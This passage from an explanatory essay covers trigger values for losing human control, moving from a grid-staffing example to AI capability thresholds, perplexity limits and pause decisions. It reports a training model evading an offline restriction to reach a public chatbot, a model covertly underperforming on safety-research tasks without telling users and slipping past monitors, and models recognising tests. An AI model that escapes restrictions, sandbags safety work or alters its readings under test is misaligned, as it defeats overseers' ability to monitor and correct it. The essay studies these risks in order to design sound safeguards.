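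That lead time comes entirely from the margin for error. If the count is 8 too high, the alarm sounds at the point of no return and retraining has to start the same day. An operator whose board needs six months to decide should add those months to the 18, which raises the trigger value to 79.

The next table varies the rate at which staff leave, with staff numbers rounded up:

| Staff lost each year | Point of no return | Trigger value | Years until the alarm |
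|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 64 | 72 | 8.2 |
| 8% | 68 | 76 | 3.4 |
| 16% | 77 | 85 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 95 | 103 | Already due |

As with the flood barrier, the operator has to recalculate the trigger value whenever the loss rate changes. If the trigger stayed at 76 while the loss rate doubled to 16 percent, retraining would finish slightly late even if it began at once.

This example has a critical level but no tipping point, because the loss does not reinforce itself. It easily could, since experienced operators train new ones and each departure may slow the training of replacements. If retraining came to take three years, the trigger value would rise to 85, and the alarm would be due after two years. The floor could also rise. If AI made the grid so complex that running it by hand took 70 people, the trigger value would be 88, and the alarm would be due after 1.6 years.

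### Triggers that AI developers use

Developers of the most advanced AI systems mostly monitor the AI rather than the people around it. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, such as OpenAI's High and Critical levels. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It was the first model at that self-improvement level that OpenAI had released to the public. Passing these thresholds did not stop the release, but OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet.

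Other developers watch for similar abilities. According to Chin and colleagues, Google DeepMind's policy covers models that could undermine human control, while Meta's policy lists abilities that could help a model escape oversight, such as doing AI research on its own and recognizing when people are testing or monitoring it.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then build better ones still, gets special attention because it could supply the strong feedback that a tipping point needs. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting that it does not yet know how to safely reach a fully automated version of this process. A developer that lost the ability to check each new generation of systems might have months or less to regain it, whereas the grid operator in the example has years.

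On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model in training got around a restriction meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until it had added precautions. Because people took about ten times as long to respond as the monitor took to raise the alert, an automatic stop with review afterward would have saved much more time than a faster monitor. A false alarm here wastes some computing time, which makes automatic action easier to justify than it would be for a bank or a fishery.

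Anthropic has started to use waiting periods. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behavior matches what people intend). For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. It also wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. A fixed wait doesn't depend on an indicator, so nobody can miss the signal to start it. But it helps only with problems that people can find in that time.

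According to the same article, nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the delay took place, or where the company draws the line between capability research and the safety research it exempts. Arms control has stronger checks. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors used neutron detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Independent experts can repeat such a measurement, but no comparable one exists for the harm an AI system might do.

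### Limits measured by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a trigger that the whole industry could share. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set it out in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word or piece of a word that actually came next, the log-perplexity over n such pieces is

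L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ.

A lower value is better. Developers also call this number the pretraining loss because it measures the model after the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for completing tasks.

On OpenAI's own code, the log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, which nobody had predicted from its log-perplexity. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, without knowing what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to pass a limit based on perplexity and other measurements until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* adds that the test for passing the first limit should be whether people can monitor the models.

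A limit at 0.70 would leave little time. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had a log-perplexity of 0.876. If OpenAI had reached 0.76 by November 2026, the value was falling by roughly 0.07 a year. If a new monitoring method took a year to build, the alarm would have to sound at 0.77, which OpenAI would already have passed. This is a rough estimate from two models, but a designer should make the same calculation for any capability threshold.

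Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models, with scores from a broad index of capabilities:

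| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning, which the loss does not measure (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

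Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game. A developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and put the rest of its computing power into reinforcement learning. That could make matters worse, because badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including capability tests after all training is complete, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and independent auditors working inside the companies.

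His objection rules out a trigger based on the loss alone. It is weaker against OpenAI's proposal, which includes other measurements, and Pachocki lists the failure to count later training as a weakness. An alarm that sounds when either the loss or the capability score passes its trigger value would accommodate both positions. A developer would then gain nothing by moving effort from one stage of training to the other, although the extra indicator would cause more false alarms.

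Capability tests are useful as indicators only for a limited time. Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a widely used exam, rose from 43.9 percent for GPT-3 to 90.2 percent for GPT-4.1. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so no honest score can go much above 93 percent, and further progress hardly shows. The loss also has a limit, a minimum value that nobody knows. As models approach it, the same fall in the loss will mean a larger gain in ability, so equal steps in the loss will not give equal warning.

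The proposal is not yet a complete trigger. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that it does not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The developers also calculate the loss on different text, so a loss of 0.70 at one company is not equivalent to 0.70 at another.

### When the AI can change its own readings

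Unlike lakes, AI systems can increasingly tell when they are being tested, and they may then behave differently than they do in normal use. OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognized tests than that GPT-6 Astra did. Anthropic's larger models scored better on its automated alignment tests, but Kaplan cautions that these models are also more aware of being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

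In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research and about 16 percent in matched tasks presented as capabilities work. The model did not tell users that it was doing less on the safety tasks. Mowshowitz quotes these results in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In most of the sessions where staff first noticed the problem, OpenAI's monitors did not flag it as misalignment.

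OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically obstructing safety research. The simplest explanation is that it did less work on some tasks because of ethical doubts, instead of refusing openly. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI could not establish why. The motive matters less for a trigger than the effect. If a model did equally poor work on a test of dangerous abilities, its score would be about 63 percent of the true value, and an alarm set at 50 would not sound until the true score reached 80.

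The shortfall is hard to correct because it varies between models. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially none, so a correction based on that model would have failed on the next one. Designers who calibrate an indicator on one generation of AI should assume that it may stop working on the next.

A silent alarm is much less reassuring when the test results may be distorted. Suppose a test has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, and the prior probability of danger is 5 percent. If the alarm stays silent, the probability falls to 0.6 percent. If a dangerous model could hide its abilities half the time, the hit rate would be 45 percent, and silence would lower the probability only to 3.1 percent. An alarm would still raise it to 19 percent, compared with 32 percent without the distortion. A designer should therefore take alarms seriously and give much less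 weight to silence.

The best protection is to base part of the trigger on things the AI cannot affect. People can count qualified staff, run drills and plant errors without using the system they are checking. When testing the AI itself, they can keep the raw records where it cannot change them, make tests resemble ordinary work, and present the same task in different ways, as OpenAI did. An unexplained difference in results between the versions should itself count as a warning.

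Companies can also distort the readings if they have a reason to. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the more money a limit on AI costs, the harder firms will try to get around it. A grid operator that must pay for retraining when the count reaches 76 may classify managers as control-room staff to keep the count from reaching that number. An outside body should therefore run the skills tests.

### No past cases and little time

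No whole society has yet lost control to AI systems, so nobody can measure an indicator's hit rate for that event. The lack of past cases is also weak evidence about the base rate. If AI systems have been capable enough to matter for four years without a loss of control, the yearly chance of one could still be as high as 53 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Even that limit assumes that next year will resemble the last four, which is unlikely when models improve so quickly.

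False-alarm rates are easier to estimate, but designers first need to define a safe period. A company whose staff can restore manual operation in every drill is safe in that respect, so designers can count how often the other indicators raise false alarms there. They can also create small failures on purpose. An operator might let one volunteer team work only with AI for six months, then measure how much skill its members have lost and how long retraining takes. This would test two numbers in the staffing example without putting the grid at risk.

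Fast change also makes long confirmation periods less useful. If a developer produces a new model every three months and its trigger requires bad results from three successive models, confirmation takes at least six months after the first bad result. By then the developer may be using the suspect models to build their successors. Several independent tests of one model give an answer sooner, provided the tests do not share a weakness the model can exploit.

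### How much evidence to require

The argument for acting on weak evidence is that after a permanent loss of control, nobody could correct the mistake of having waited. With stakes this high and indicators this weak, following the expected-cost rule would mean taking precautions almost permanently. Waiting for better evidence is also riskier than usual because the people and institutions that would have to respond may be getting weaker in the meantime.

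False alarms could also do great harm. OpenAI points to faster scientific discovery, new treatments for disease and better defenses against cyberattacks, all of which a pause would delay. If a patient dies waiting for a delayed drug, the false alarm has harmed that patient, even though nobody will know which patient it was. Kulveit and colleagues agree that limiting AI means giving up some of its benefits, and warn that countries that accept limits may lose power to countries that do not. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

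How much evidence to require depends on the action. Keeping 76 people able to run a grid costs little compared with a blackout that nobody can end. If the precaution costs 1 unit, the blackout would cost 500 units and the staff would prevent it 80 percent of the time, the precaution is worthwhile when the probability of such a blackout is above 1/(0.8 × 500), or 0.25 percent.

A pause in developing AI is harder to justify, because it may prevent little and could backfire. Suppose a one-year pause by a single developer does 1 unit of harm, permanent loss of control would do 10,000, and the pause has a 1 percent chance of preventing that loss if it would otherwise happen. If the pause carried no risk of its own, it would be worthwhile when the probability of losing control was above 1 percent. Now suppose the pause also has a 0.1 percent chance of causing an equal disaster by letting a less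 careful competitor take the lead. By the formula for actions with risks of their own, this adds 0.1 percent divided by 1 percent, or 10 percentage points, so the trigger value rises to 11 percent. If an agreement among developers cut that added risk to 0.01 percent, the trigger value would fall to 2 percent.

In this example, the main disagreement is about what competitors would do, and the size of the catastrophe hardly matters. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow them so closely. It concludes that restricting American developers' computing power or methods would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. Longer delays before release would probably preserve the lead, since Chinese developers would have fewer new models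 to learn from. If that is right, pausing unilaterally is less dangerous than many people assume, though the estimate covers only one pair of competitors.

Operators of essential services should therefore take inexpensive precautions before any alarm, such as keeping a minimum number of trained people and holding regular drills, much as banks hold some extra capital before any warning. When the staff count, the drill times or the catch rate for planted errors passes its trigger value, the operator should stop handing further decisions to AI and start retraining staff. For AI developers, one serious warning is enough to justify stopping a training run for a few days while people investigate. A pause of months needs stronger evidence or an agreement that others will pause too, which developers should negotiate in advance.
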